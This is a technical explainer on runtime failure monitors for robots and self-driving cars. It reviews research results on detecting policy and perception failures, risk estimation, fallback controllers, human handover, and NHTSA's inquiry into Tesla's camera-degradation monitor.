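*Advanced RAIM* explains that service history can't establish low enough fault probabilities for satellite navigation, even if fault rates never change. Aviation authorities therefore also need published commitments from the satellite operators, including limits on how often faults begin and how long the operators take to remove them. An operator can base such a commitment on knowledge of its clocks and ground stations. A manufacturer seems to have no similar basis for a commitment about a neural network that may not recognize an overturned truck.

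The records can also be biased. Suppose a company finds its perception failures by looking for disagreements between the camera and the lidar, then uses those failures to test a monitor that makes the same comparison. The monitor will catch every recorded failure, even if there are 3,000 of them, because failures in which both sensors missed the same pedestrian were never recorded. To find those, the company needs a source of truth that the monitor doesn't use, such as hand labels for a random sample of drives.

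## Monitoring robots that go straight from images to actions

Most of the checks described above need an intermediate output, such as a list of obstacles or an estimated position. An end-to-end policy, a single network that turns camera images directly into motor commands, may not produce one. If the car at the pedestrian crossing used such a policy, there would be no list of obstacles from the camera to compare with the lidar's. If the car then failed to brake, a monitor couldn't trace the failure to the camera detector or the fusion module, because the car would have neither.

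Many robot arms already work this way. Their policies usually learn by imitation. People demonstrate a task by controlling the robot, and the network learns to reproduce their movements. A vision-language-action model also reads a written instruction, such as "place the cup on the coaster", so one network can attempt many tasks. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at tasks they have trained on, but in only 30–60% of attempts at new ones. Failures are therefore much easier to collect from robot arms than from vehicles on the road.

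### What a monitor can still observe

A monitor can still examine the network's internal features, its proposed actions and the progress of the task, or use a second model to interpret the video. This evidence concerns whether the task is failing rather than whether perception is wrong. A task can fail even when perception is correct, for example when a robot locates a cup correctly but drops it.

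Researchers test these monitors on recordings of successful and failed runs. They often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of two percentages: the share of failed runs in which the monitor raises an alarm and the share of successful runs in which it raises no alarm. Guessing gives 50%. Researchers usually measure detection time from the start of the run rather than from the moment something went wrong.

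### Inconsistent actions

A policy that proposes very different actions for the same image may be failing, or it may have learned from people who demonstrated the task in different ways. For example, it may correctly propose passing an obstacle on either side. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that the sampled actions can therefore vary greatly from one moment to the next, which makes failures harder to detect.

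Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, look instead for changes in the whole range of proposals. Their policy proposes a chunk of several actions, carries out the first few and then proposes a new chunk, so successive chunks overlap. At each step, the monitor samples many chunks and measures the statistical distance D between the old and new proposals for the moments that both cover. It then adds up these distances:

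η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ

If half the proposals pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and the next set splits the same way, D is close to zero, even though two individual proposals may go opposite ways. If 90% of one set go left and 90% of the next go right, D is large, and the robot may be about to hit the obstacle. The monitor, called STAC, raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

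In one simulated task, two mobile robots had to close a box. Changing the box's size reduced the policy's success rate from 91% to 41%. STAC caught 99% of the failures with the new boxes and raised false alarms on 7% of the successes. Three monitors that looked for unfamiliar images raised an alarm on every success, because they couldn't distinguish unfamiliar boxes from boxes the robots couldn't close.

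A policy can also do the wrong thing consistently, for example by stopping halfway or putting an object in the wrong place. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC caught only 44% of them.

### A second model that watches the task

To catch such failures, Agia and colleagues gave a vision-language model, GPT-4o, a description of the task, the time limit and the video so far, and asked whether the robot was failing. The video was essential, because with only a single image GPT-4o classified every run of the box task as a failure. Their combined monitor, Sentinel, raises an alarm if either STAC or the vision-language model does, and it caught 93% of the failures that were mostly stalls and similar errors.

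They also tested Sentinel on a real robot pushing a chair, in 10 failed and 10 successful runs:

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average detection time from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel (both) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

All ten failures were caught, but with so few, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The detection times in the table apparently leave out the wait for GPT-4o's answer, because it took 14 seconds on average to respond, longer than its average detection time. Agia and colleagues argue that a stalled robot rarely needs urgent help. That is reasonable for a robot handling a chair, but a car that drifts steadily out of its lane is also behaving consistently, and it needs help in less than 14 seconds.

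A smaller model trained for the job can answer faster. Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) built *RoboMonitor* from a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters. They first trained the model's visual part on 25 hours of robot recordings without failure labels, partly by having it predict what the cameras would show after a given action. They then fine-tuned the monitor on up to 100 labelled runs of four tasks. RoboMonitor takes the instruction and eight successive moments of video, and estimates the current phase of the task, such as "pick" or "place", and the probabilities that the robot has failed or finished. It doesn't need access to the policy.

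RoboMonitor detected failures with an average precision of 72.0% on 66 test runs. Average precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over settings that catch increasing shares of the failures. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a general model for robots that Google DeepMind released in July 2026, scored 32.5% after seeing a few labelled examples. But RoboMonitor's advantage depended on having enough labels. With 52 labelled runs instead of 100, it scored 45.9%, while Robometer, a model designed to measure task progress, scored 59.4% after the same fine-tuning.

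Ajith and colleagues then used the monitor to trigger recovery actions in 40 simulated trials of sorting tools and 40 real trials of packing reels:

| | Sorting tools (simulated) | Packing reels (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 11 of 12 | 15 of 18 |
| Successful recoveries | 11 of 11 | 13 of 15 |
| Trials completed | 39 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| False recovery triggers | 0 | 0 |

These trials are stronger evidence of usefulness than recorded runs because the robots acted on the alarms, but the samples are very small. With 15 of 18 failures detected, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 59% to 96%. No false triggers in 40 trials is compatible with a true false-trigger rate of up to 7% of trials. The monitor takes 180–200 milliseconds to process each window of video, but the paper doesn't report how long after a failure the alarm came.

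### Unfamiliar observations and internal features

Failures are expensive to label and too varied to list in advance, so some monitors learn only from successes. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared several scores of this kind in a framework called FAIL-Detect. The most consistent one uses the observation o, a list of numbers describing the camera images and the robot's joints, and a network f trained on observations from successful demonstrations. The score is

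‖o + f(o)‖²

Xu and colleagues train a network f to point from an observation o towards random noise, and interpret o + f(o) as a noise value that is improbable if o is unfamiliar. However, they calculate this value in a single step, and the best possible output for that step is −o, because the noise has a mean of zero and doesn't depend on o. That output would make o + f(o), and so the score, zero. In practice, the score therefore measures the network's error, which should be small on familiar observations and larger on new ones.

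The threshold varies during the run, because a score that is normal while the gripper closes may be suspicious while the arm is moving freely. In simulation, thresholds for the main policy came from hundreds of successful runs, and tests used 1,000 to 2,000 runs per setting. On a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill, thresholds came from at most about 30 successful runs, and tests used 20 or 50. The best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These averages seem to use whichever score did best in each setting, so engineers who must choose one in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

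When the towel started out crumpled or had a new colour, the monitor, using thresholds set on ordinary runs, sometimes flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successes were so slow or jerky that they should perhaps count as failures. They also found that the scores sometimes depended more on whether the gripper was open than on the images. A monitor like that could miss a visual error if the arm moved normally.

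Their results for STAC were much worse than those of Agia and colleagues. In a task where successful runs took 151 steps on average, STAC's average detection time was 352 steps. This is partly because STAC compares a running total with the totals of complete successful runs, so the total may take a long time to reach the threshold after an early problem. With a threshold that changed over time, the average fell to 119 steps. STAC also took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for the score above, because it sampled 256 chunks.

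*SAFE* uses failed runs as well as successful ones. It trains a small network to turn the features from the last layer of a vision-language-action model into a failure score. People only have to label each run as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong. In a plot of one model's features, those from failing runs lay close together even across different tasks, so the researchers hoped that a monitor trained on some tasks would work on others.

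Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, the simpler version of SAFE had an AUROC of 0.81 on tasks it was trained on and 0.78 on new ones. The best other method averaged 0.74 on new tasks. The probabilities that OpenVLA, one of the tested models, assigned to its own actions were little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.54. SAFE adds less than 1 millisecond per step. It also did best on a real arm, in a test of 13 tasks with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. But another version of SAFE did only about as well on the arm as a simple distance from stored features, which suggests that most of the useful information is in the features themselves.

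### Recognizing a failure and predicting one

An alarm raised after the robot drops a glass is too late to save it. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to detect failures and another to predict them. The detector uses the current images to estimate how likely it is that the run is failing. The predictor uses the same images and the action the policy has just proposed to estimate what the detector's features will be after that action. The detector's final layer then scores those estimated features. Either network can trigger an alarm.

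Liu and colleagues counted which network caught which failures in 150 simulated runs of OpenVLA and 150 of another model, π₀, at one threshold setting:

| Source of the alarm | OpenVLA: failed runs | OpenVLA: successful runs | π₀: failed runs | π₀: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |
| Predictor only | 17 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Detector only | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Neither | 13 | 54 | 9 | 87 |

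Together, the two networks caught 62 of OpenVLA's 75 failures, but they also raised false alarms on 21 of its 75 successful runs (28%). For π₀, they caught 51 of 60 failures and raised false alarms on only 3 of 90 successful runs (3%). The same design's false alarm rate can therefore differ widely between policies.

The predictor clearly uses the proposed action. Replacing each action with one from another run of the same task lowered its balanced accuracy on OpenVLA from 76% to 67%. It is less certain whether the predictor forecasts the action's result. OpenVLA proposes one action at a time, so the predictor looks only one control step ahead, yet it helped most with this model. With π₀, looking 1, 5 or 10 steps ahead gave almost the same balanced accuracy. Much of the benefit may come from having the proposed action as an input rather than from forecasting its result.

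To check whether alarms came early, Liu and colleagues asked a vision-language model to mark approximately when each failure began. For the failures ReAP caught, its alarms came before that moment by an average of 8% of the run's length for OpenVLA and 5% for π₀. Early alarms alone don't prove that a monitor predicts failures. Another method, Diff-DAgger, had an even longer lead on π₀ and caught nearly every failure, but it also raised alarms on most successes, so its balanced accuracy was 53%.

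On a real two-armed robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. Judging by the policies' success rates, only about 10 to 20 of the 40 test runs for each task were failures. With 10 failures, missing one more lowers balanced accuracy by 5 points, so the difference between ReAP's 90.0% and the next best method's 89.3% on the plates is too small to show which method is better. The researchers recorded the alarms but did not let them affect the robot. The detector takes about 10 milliseconds, and the predictor adds 14 milliseconds to the policy's own running time.

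The comparison with SAFE also depends on how much early warning matters. When Liu and colleagues trained SAFE with their own labels, which rise gradually from 0 to 1 during a failed run, its balanced accuracy on OpenVLA was 69%, below ReAP's 77%. With labels of 1 throughout a failed run, SAFE reached 80%, but its alarms came very late. On three tasks that none of the monitors had trained on, ReAP's balanced accuracy fell to 68%, even with thresholds set on those tasks, and SAFE's was 65%.

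### What becomes of fault identification

Suppose a robot arm closes its gripper 3 centimetres to the left of a cup. The network may have misjudged the cup's position, or it may have represented the position correctly and produced the wrong movement. A bent gripper could also cause this miss. The video shows an empty gripper in each case, so in diagnosability theory the faults share a syndrome. It may not make sense to ask whether perception failed, because the network may have no separate representation of the cup's position.

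The monitors described here aren't designed to answer this question. STAC and GPT-4o distinguish erratic behaviour from lack of progress, but misperception could cause either. RoboMonitor's phase estimate shows when a failure happened, which narrows the search for the cause but doesn't identify it. Liu and colleagues mention several vision-language models that can describe or diagnose failures, including AHA, Guardian and ViFailback. But even a correct description, such as "the gripper missed the cup", can be consistent with all three explanations.

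More evidence could separate some of the causes. If a depth camera shows that the gripper closed around the cup and the cup then slipped out, the grasp is more likely to be at fault than perception. Engineers could also train a small network, called a probe, to read the cup's position from the policy's features. If the probe's estimate is 3 centimetres too far left, misperception becomes more likely. This isn't proof, because the policy may not use the information the probe reads.

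A robot doesn't always need to know why it failed in order to recover. RoboMonitor's alarms led to 26 recovery attempts, 24 of which succeeded without a diagnosis. If the arm missed a reel by chance, trying again makes sense whatever the cause, with few exceptions. If there is dirt on the lens, the second attempt will probably fail in the same way, and the repeated failure is evidence of a lasting fault. A car approaching a pedestrian can't use this method because it has no second attempt. Developers also need to know the cause to choose the right fix, since more training images won't help if the gripper is bent.

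### Whether to keep a perception output

The main reason to keep an explicit perception output is that a monitor can check it before the robot acts. If a car's network has to report obstacles as well as steer, a monitor can compare the reported obstacles with those detected by lidar while there is still time to brake. Tracking task progress doesn't provide this warning, because a car about to hit someone may still be progressing normally along its route. With a list of obstacles, engineers can also use the methods for counting and identifying faults again, and investigators have a record they can read.

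However, the list is useful evidence only if the policy depends on it. If the network produces obstacles and steering commands as two separate outputs, it can list the pedestrian correctly and still steer towards her. Engineers can prevent this by making the list the only input to the part that steers, but then that part can't use anything the list leaves out. For some tasks it is hard to say what the list should contain. A crumpled towel has no obvious set of objects and positions, and the towel-folding policy worked without one. Many of the failures in these experiments, such as a dropped hammer, might not appear as errors in an obstacle list.

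Engineers can avoid part of this dilemma by running a separate detector beside the policy and comparing its output with the proposed action. If the lidar detects something solid on the policy's chosen path, the monitor can raise an alarm without any information about what the policy perceived. The alarm wouldn't identify the fault, and the detector can miss the same pedestrian as the policy. For a vehicle among people, the check is still probably worth the extra sensor and computing time. For a robot folding towels, where most mistakes do little harm and a second attempt often works, monitoring the task may be enough.

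## From an alarm to safe behaviour

An alarm is useful only if the robot responds to it well. The right response depends on how much harm the failure could do, how much time is left to act and which sensors still work.

### Which failures matter

Standard detection scores weight a missed pedestrian directly ahead and a missed vehicle parked on the far side of a divided road equally, although only the first error is likely to hurt anyone.

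Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, instead measure how much an error changes the car's plan. They trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will be over about the next four seconds, given a list of objects. The network runs once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. The score, called PKL, compares the two predictions:

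PKL = Σ p(x | true objects) × ln( p(x | true objects) / p(x | detected objects) )

The sum covers every future moment and every position x on a grid of 0.3-metre squares. A simplified example has one moment and two outcomes, "stopped" and "driving on". Their probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.1 with the pedestrian in the list, and 0.1 and 0.9 without her. PKL is then 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. Missing the parked vehicle might shift the probability of stopping only from 0.10 to 0.11, which gives a PKL of about 0.0005.

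Philion and colleagues tested the score on nuScenes, a set of street recordings from Boston and Singapore. When they deleted five vehicles from each scene, PKL rose more if the vehicles were close or fast, while the dataset's standard score hardly changed. They also showed online workers pairs of flawed detections from 75 scenes in which the two scores ranked the danger of the errors differently. Of 730 responses, 79% matched PKL's ranking. Some of the workers' comments suggest that they misunderstood the task, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain.

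PKL depends on the planner. If the planner ignores pedestrians, failing to detect one doesn't affect the score. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) advises comparing such scores only when they come from the same planner. PKL also measures how much a plan changes, not how dangerous the change is, so an error that moves the car into an equally safe lane can get a high score. A car can't compute PKL while driving because the calculation needs the true objects, but engineers can use it to compare detectors or choose test cases.

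### Estimating risk while driving

Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, replace the true scene with a plausible one. Suppose the radar has detected an obstacle that the camera missed, and the monitor has identified the camera as faulty. The method then works as follows:

1. It builds an alternative scene that contains the obstacle.
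2. A prediction program generates 1,000 possible futures for the perceived scene and 1,000 for the alternative, all with the car's current plan.
3. It gives each future a cost, which is higher when the car comes dangerously close to something.
4. It estimates how likely the alternative scene is to be dangerous when the perceived scene is not.

If A is the cost in the perceived scene and B the cost in the alternative, the last quantity is

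relative risk = Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

The threshold θ is set so that a chosen share p of the perceived futures have a cost below it. A and B are related because they share most of the scene, but the program can't observe how they are related. It therefore calculates a lower bound that holds for any relationship between them, and raises an alarm if the bound exceeds 0.9.

With p = 0.95 and a confidence of 90%, this means that at least 944 of the 1,000 alternative futures must have a higher cost than about 99% of the perceived ones. Missing a pedestrian who is standing in the car's path would easily meet this condition, but missing a parked vehicle across the divide would not. If the missed pedestrian is at the kerb and steps out in only half of the futures, and the other half have no higher cost than before, the lower bound is only 0.43 and there is no alarm. A 50% chance of hitting someone is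 surely worth braking for, so a limit of 0.9 seems too high for this case.

Antonante and colleagues designed 100 simulated scenarios by hand, each with at least one perception failure, and 24 of them ended in a collision. The counts below follow from the percentages they report:

| Method | Collisions predicted (of 24) | False alarms (of 76) | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk, p = 0.90 | 23 | 19 | 5.3 s |
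| Relative risk, p = 0.99 | 22 | 5 | 4.7 s |
| Probability of collision | 22 | 57 | 4.3 s |
| Worst case | 23 | 71 | 7.1 s |

The worst-case method assumes that other road users may try to hit the car, so it raised an alarm in nearly every scenario. Relative risk removed most of these false alarms but missed one more collision.

The paper's guarantee for the best setting, p = 0.99, does not hold. With 1,000 samples, the printed formula requires a cost that 102.9% of the perceived futures stay below, which is impossible, so the formula could never raise an alarm. The software presumably substitutes something else, such as the largest cost in the sample. About 15,000 samples would be enough for the formula to work as printed.

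### Judging relevance when the scene may be wrong

To decide whether a failure matters, the car needs to know what is really around it, but perception may have got that wrong. Antonante and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by creating each alternative scene by adding a little noise, about 0.2 metres in position, to the simulator's true scene. They tested the risk estimate but left reconstructing the scene for future work.

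On the road, the car has to build the alternative scenes from its own sensor data. Antonante and colleagues require the true scene to be among them, and argue that it will be if at least one module was right. If every sensor misses a pedestrian, no alternative contains her and the estimated risk is zero.

When a camera and a lidar disagree and the diagnosis doesn't identify which is wrong, a program could give each version of the scene a 50% chance. Half of the alternative futures would then match the perceived ones, and the lower bound would again be about 0.43, which would not trigger an alarm. It would be safer to calculate the risk separately for each version and respond to the worst.

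Relative risk also misses errors that make the scene look more dangerous than it is. If the camera falsely detects a pedestrian, the alternative scene is less dangerous than the perceived one, so there is no alarm and the car may brake hard for nothing. PKL does penalize such errors. In the nuScenes tests, the error it penalized most was a false obstacle right in front of the car.

A harmless failure can also become dangerous when the plan changes. If a robot fails to detect a car in the next lane, the failure makes no difference until the robot changes lanes, which it may well do because that lane appears empty. A monitor should therefore record the failures it has dismissed and check them against every new plan.

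### The distance needed to stop

Suppose a car travels at speed v, brakes at a, and takes a time L from the onset of a danger to the start of braking. It needs a distance

D = vL + v² / (2a)

At 30 metres per second, with L = 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the vehicle travels 45 metres before braking and 75 metres while braking, or 120 metres in total. The Apollo monitor ran its tests every 0.3 seconds, and the relative-risk program took another 0.29 seconds on average, which leaves about 0.9 of the 1.5 seconds to confirm the alarm, choose a response and apply the brakes.

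If fog limits sight to 80 metres, the same equation gives the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time:

v = −aL + √( (aL)² + 2aD )

| Who responds | Delay | Distance to stop from 30 m/s | Safe speed with 80 m of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car | 1.5 s | 120 m | 23 m/s |
| A person who needs 5 s to take over | 5 s | 225 m | 13 m/s |

If a car enters the fog at 30 metres per second and meets a stationary truck, it will hit the truck at about 22 metres per second with the automatic system braking, and at full speed with a person braking. On a slippery road where the brakes can slow the car by only 3 metres per second squared, the safe speed for the automatic system falls from 23 to 18 metres per second.

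Any alarm about the truck itself comes too late to solve this. The car has to slow down when its detection range shrinks, before it misses an obstacle. These figures also assume stationary obstacles, and an oncoming vehicle leaves less room to stop.

### Slowing down or dropping a sensor

Slowing down is often a good first response to an uncertain alarm. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the monitor time for more tests. This response works only if the traffic behind can react and the car can estimate how far its sensors currently reach.

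Dropping the faulty sensor lets the robot continue, but only if the diagnosis is right. If two of three sensors share an error, the robot may drop the correct one. The remaining sensors must also be enough for the task. A lidar can replace a camera for finding solid objects, but not for reading the colour of a traffic light.

Until the diagnosis is reliable, a car can treat an obstacle as real if any sensor reports it. This protects pedestrians but causes some unnecessary braking.

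### Switching to a simpler system

A Simplex design pairs a capable controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simple one that they can. The capable controller runs until safety is at risk, then the simple one takes over. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to missed obstacles. Apollo drives the car, while a second program, Depth Clustering, looks for obstacles in the lidar data. It relies on geometry alone, using the slope between neighbouring points to separate solid objects from the road.

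The second program doesn't classify anything, because a car has to avoid a solid object whatever it is. Whenever either list of obstacles changes, the system does three things:

1. It looks for obstacles from Depth Clustering that Apollo's list doesn't cover.
2. For each one, it checks whether the car and the obstacle could meet within the time the car needs to stop.
3. If they could, it brakes.

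Because the method is geometric, Bansal and colleagues could calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the program to detect it at a given distance. Putting that distance into the stopping formula gives a speed limit. In their simulated set-up, the limit was 17.7 metres per second for the rear of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high.

This limit implies a guaranteed detection distance of only about 21 metres, although the lidar's range was 100 metres. The limit also assumes a delay of 0.01 seconds and braking at 7.5 metres per second squared. With the delay of 1.5 seconds used above, it would fall to 9.8 metres per second, or 35 kilometres per hour.

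The researchers also tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes of real driving from a public Waymo dataset. In 7,565 cases, a labelled obstacle posed a risk of collision. An automatic check accepted 7,402 of the detections, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by eye. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the detector had split into two boxes, and concluded that the detector had missed no obstacles. This is encouraging, but many of the cases are the same obstacles in successive frames, so there are far fewer than 7,565 independent cases.

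The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car. It doesn't cover a pedestrian who walks into the car's path, even though the system would brake if it detected a risk of hitting her. The detection model also omits the steps that reduce false detections, so it sets no limit on unnecessary braking.

### Keeping a way out at all times

A fallback can also fail because the robot is in the wrong place when it needs one. For example, a delivery drone that loses its vision above a busy road can't safely land there. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this with model predictive control, in which a robot plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then replans.

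Their controller makes two plans at every step, one for the task and one for an emergency. The emergency plan may use only the measurements that will still work if perception fails, and it must end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe without perception. One example is the set of states in which the robot is on the ground away from the road. Both plans must begin with the same action, so if an alarm comes at the next step, the robot has already started a valid emergency plan and only has to finish it.

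Here is a simplified version of their drone example, with invented numbers. A drone flies at 9 metres per second towards a road 7 metres wide and plans every half second. It can brake at 3 metres per second squared while descending, and touches down as it stops. If it loses its vision, it can still measure its speed, but its position estimate becomes less certain. It must therefore land within 4 seconds of its last good position estimate, and at least 2 metres from the road to allow for wind and error.

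| Time | Distance to the road | Speed | Emergency plan | Landing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | 9 m/s | Fly on for 0.5 s, then brake | 2 m before the road |
| 0.5 s | 15.5 m | 9 m/s | Brake at once | 2 m before the road |
| 1 s | 11.4 m | 7.5 m/s | Fly on for 1.5 s, then brake | 2.25 m beyond the road |
| 1.5 s | 7.6 m | 7.5 m/s | Vision fails: fly on for 1 s, then brake | 2.25 m beyond the road |

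At 0.5 seconds, the drone has to brake. If it flew on for another half second and then lost its vision, braking would land it 2.5 metres into the road, and flying as far as the 4 seconds allow would take it exactly to the far edge, which is too close. The only emergency plan that works begins with braking, so the normal plan must too. Half a second later, the drone is slower and nearer, and it could now land on the far side if it lost its vision, so it can cross without slowing any further.

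In the simulation by Sinha and colleagues, the drone behaved similarly, slowing down before the road and then switching to a landing place on the other side. With a controller that looked for an emergency plan only after the failure, the drone crash-landed on the road. Both tests used wind of limited strength and a perfect monitor.

A second experiment used a real monitoring method in a flight simulator. An aircraft taxied along a runway while a network estimated its position from camera images. The network had learned from 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings. In one set of 20 runs, rain started after 20 seconds and the aircraft left the runway every time. The fallback was to brake to a stop, which needed only a speed measurement.

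The alarm threshold was set by conformal calibration on 100 recorded runs in varied weather. The calibration used one alarm score from each run with a failure, taken when the position error first became too large. In 900 test runs, the miss rate stayed within its bound at every setting. False alarms were close to zero even with a permitted miss rate of 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and over 80% of the runs that it cut short would otherwise have ended in failure.

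The guarantee assumes that the mix of weather is the same in calibration and use, and that the speed measurement is always correct. Sinha and colleagues say their method needs far fewer samples than training the network did. The saving is smaller than it sounds, because the 100 calibration samples are whole runs while the 40,000 training samples are single images, and finding the first failure in each run requires knowing the true position throughout.

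### Handing over to a person

A person can understand a situation that the robot wasn't programmed to handle, but needs time to do so. In the relative-risk experiment, warnings at the best setting came an average of 4.7 seconds before a collision, with a median of 3.0 seconds. A driver who needs 5 seconds to take over would have been too late for at least half of those collisions.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a July 2026 survey of robot safety, adds that people need the right information and the authority to act. It considers human intervention weak protection when a problem is detected late. A message such as "perception fault" is of little use to a driver who has just looked up, whereas "camera blind, obstacle ahead" at least indicates where to look.

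Handover therefore works best after the robot has made itself safe. A car can slow down or stop and then ask a remote operator how to get round an obstacle. If the person has to prevent the crash, the car should already be driving slowly enough to give them time to take over, which is about 13 metres per second in the fog example.

If only one alarm in a thousand is real, a supervisor will probably learn to assume the next one is false. Alerting the supervisor only to failures that matter, and recording the rest silently, should help. But the filter that selects those failures can also be wrong, and a supervisor who hears one alarm a year may be badly out of practice at responding.

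### When stopping is dangerous

According to the 2026 survey, no response is safe for every robot, not even stopping, which seems like the natural last resort. A walking robot that freezes may fall over, and a robot arm that goes limp may drop its load on someone. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway could cause a crash that its perception failure alone would not have caused.

Designers therefore have to choose a recovery set for each robot and situation. For a car on a motorway, it might be the hard shoulder, but the car needs localization to get there. If localization has failed, the car may only be able to brake in its lane.

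Even that is difficult without sight. From 30 metres per second, the car travels 75 metres while braking. If its direction is off by one degree, it drifts 1.3 metres sideways over that distance. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it would leave the lane. On a straight road, an error of half a degree would keep it in the lane.

The fallback can also depend on the sensor that has failed. Perception Simplex and part of Apollo both rely on lidar, so thick fog can blind both. Bansal and colleagues lower the speed limit as the lidar's range shrinks, which works only if the car measures that range correctly. The fallback of Sinha and colleagues doesn't use the camera, but the same fault could still affect both. The survey notes that redundant parts may share power, software or calibration, and a power failure could disable the camera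 and the speed sensor together.

### When the alarm flickers

An alarm can stop while the danger is still there, as in the deer scenario, so a robot needs a rule for when to return to normal operation. After an alarm, the controller by Sinha and colleagues lands the drone and never resumes normal operation. This is safe, but one false alarm ends the mission. Sinha and colleagues list a way to switch back as future work.

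A car could instead hold the alarm for a set time after the last failed test, but a short hold might run out before the car reached the obstacle. Tying the alarm to a place may work better. The car would then stay slow until it has passed the spot where the radar last detected the obstacle, or until a sensor with a clear view of the spot shows that it is empty. If the obstacle is moving, the area to avoid has to grow with time.

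### Learning from flagged cases

Alarms are also useful after the drive. If a robot's surroundings have changed, the same failure will recur until engineers retrain the module. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) discusses which data a robot should keep for retraining. A fleet records far more than anyone can store or label, and a small delivery drone can carry very little of it.

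In a well-designed system, modules often make mistakes but crashes are rare, so saving only the last few minutes of data before each crash misses many of these mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest saving the inputs the network is most uncertain about. This leaves out mistakes the network makes confidently, so a fleet should also save inputs on which sensors disagree and a small random sample.

Adding the new images to the old training set may not fix the problem either. If engineers add 100 foggy images to a million clear ones, failing on half of the foggy images raises the detector's average error by only 0.005 percentage points, so training does little to correct those failures. The network may also learn a false shortcut, for example that pedestrians in fog always appear at the one crossing where the foggy images were taken.

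Sinha and colleagues recommend collecting more varied data and noting the conditions in which it was recorded. Engineers can then train the network to do well in every group of conditions, not just on average. However, if 100 images are given as much weight as a million, the network may memorize the 100. For fog, for example, images from many places would help more than many images from one place.

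After retraining, engineers have to recalibrate the monitor with failures of the new detector, which will be harder to find if the retraining has worked. Until they have enough failures, the robot can keep to the lower speeds it used before.

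## What road investigations and recalls show about monitors

Many of the monitors described so far have run only in simulators or on recorded data. Tesla has had a monitor on public roads since 2021, and the US regulator NHTSA is investigating whether it warns drivers in time. Two recalls from 2026 concern other kinds of failure. Zoox's robotaxis might not detect heavy smoke, and Waymo's might detect a flooded lane but not stop.

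### Tesla's degradation monitor

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, as a driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to rely on cameras alone instead of cameras and radar, and it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. This monitor is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras' view, and then alert the driver.

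Resolving disagreements between sensors is a real difficulty, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued on X in August 2025 that it makes cars with radar and lidar less safe. Removing the radar eliminates its disagreements with the cameras, but the cameras can still be wrong, and the monitor then has to detect their errors from the same impaired images.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which a Reuters report in Malay Mail describes as a required step before NHTSA can seek a recall. By then the inquiry covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA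 was also examining six more recent incidents.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If this account is right, perception and its monitor failed together. NHTSA has not concluded that the system is defective.

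Tesla began work on an updated monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, it reported that Tesla's own analysis had found the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. The phrase is vague, because an alert two seconds earlier would affect a crash without necessarily preventing it. Tesla apparently didn't claim any likely effect on the other six.

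Three out of nine is also not a detection rate, because all nine cases come from drives that ended in a crash. They leave out every occasion on which the old monitor gave a timely warning, including any on which the new one would not. Even if the nine were a random sample of crashes, the true share that the update might affect could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%, at 95% confidence.

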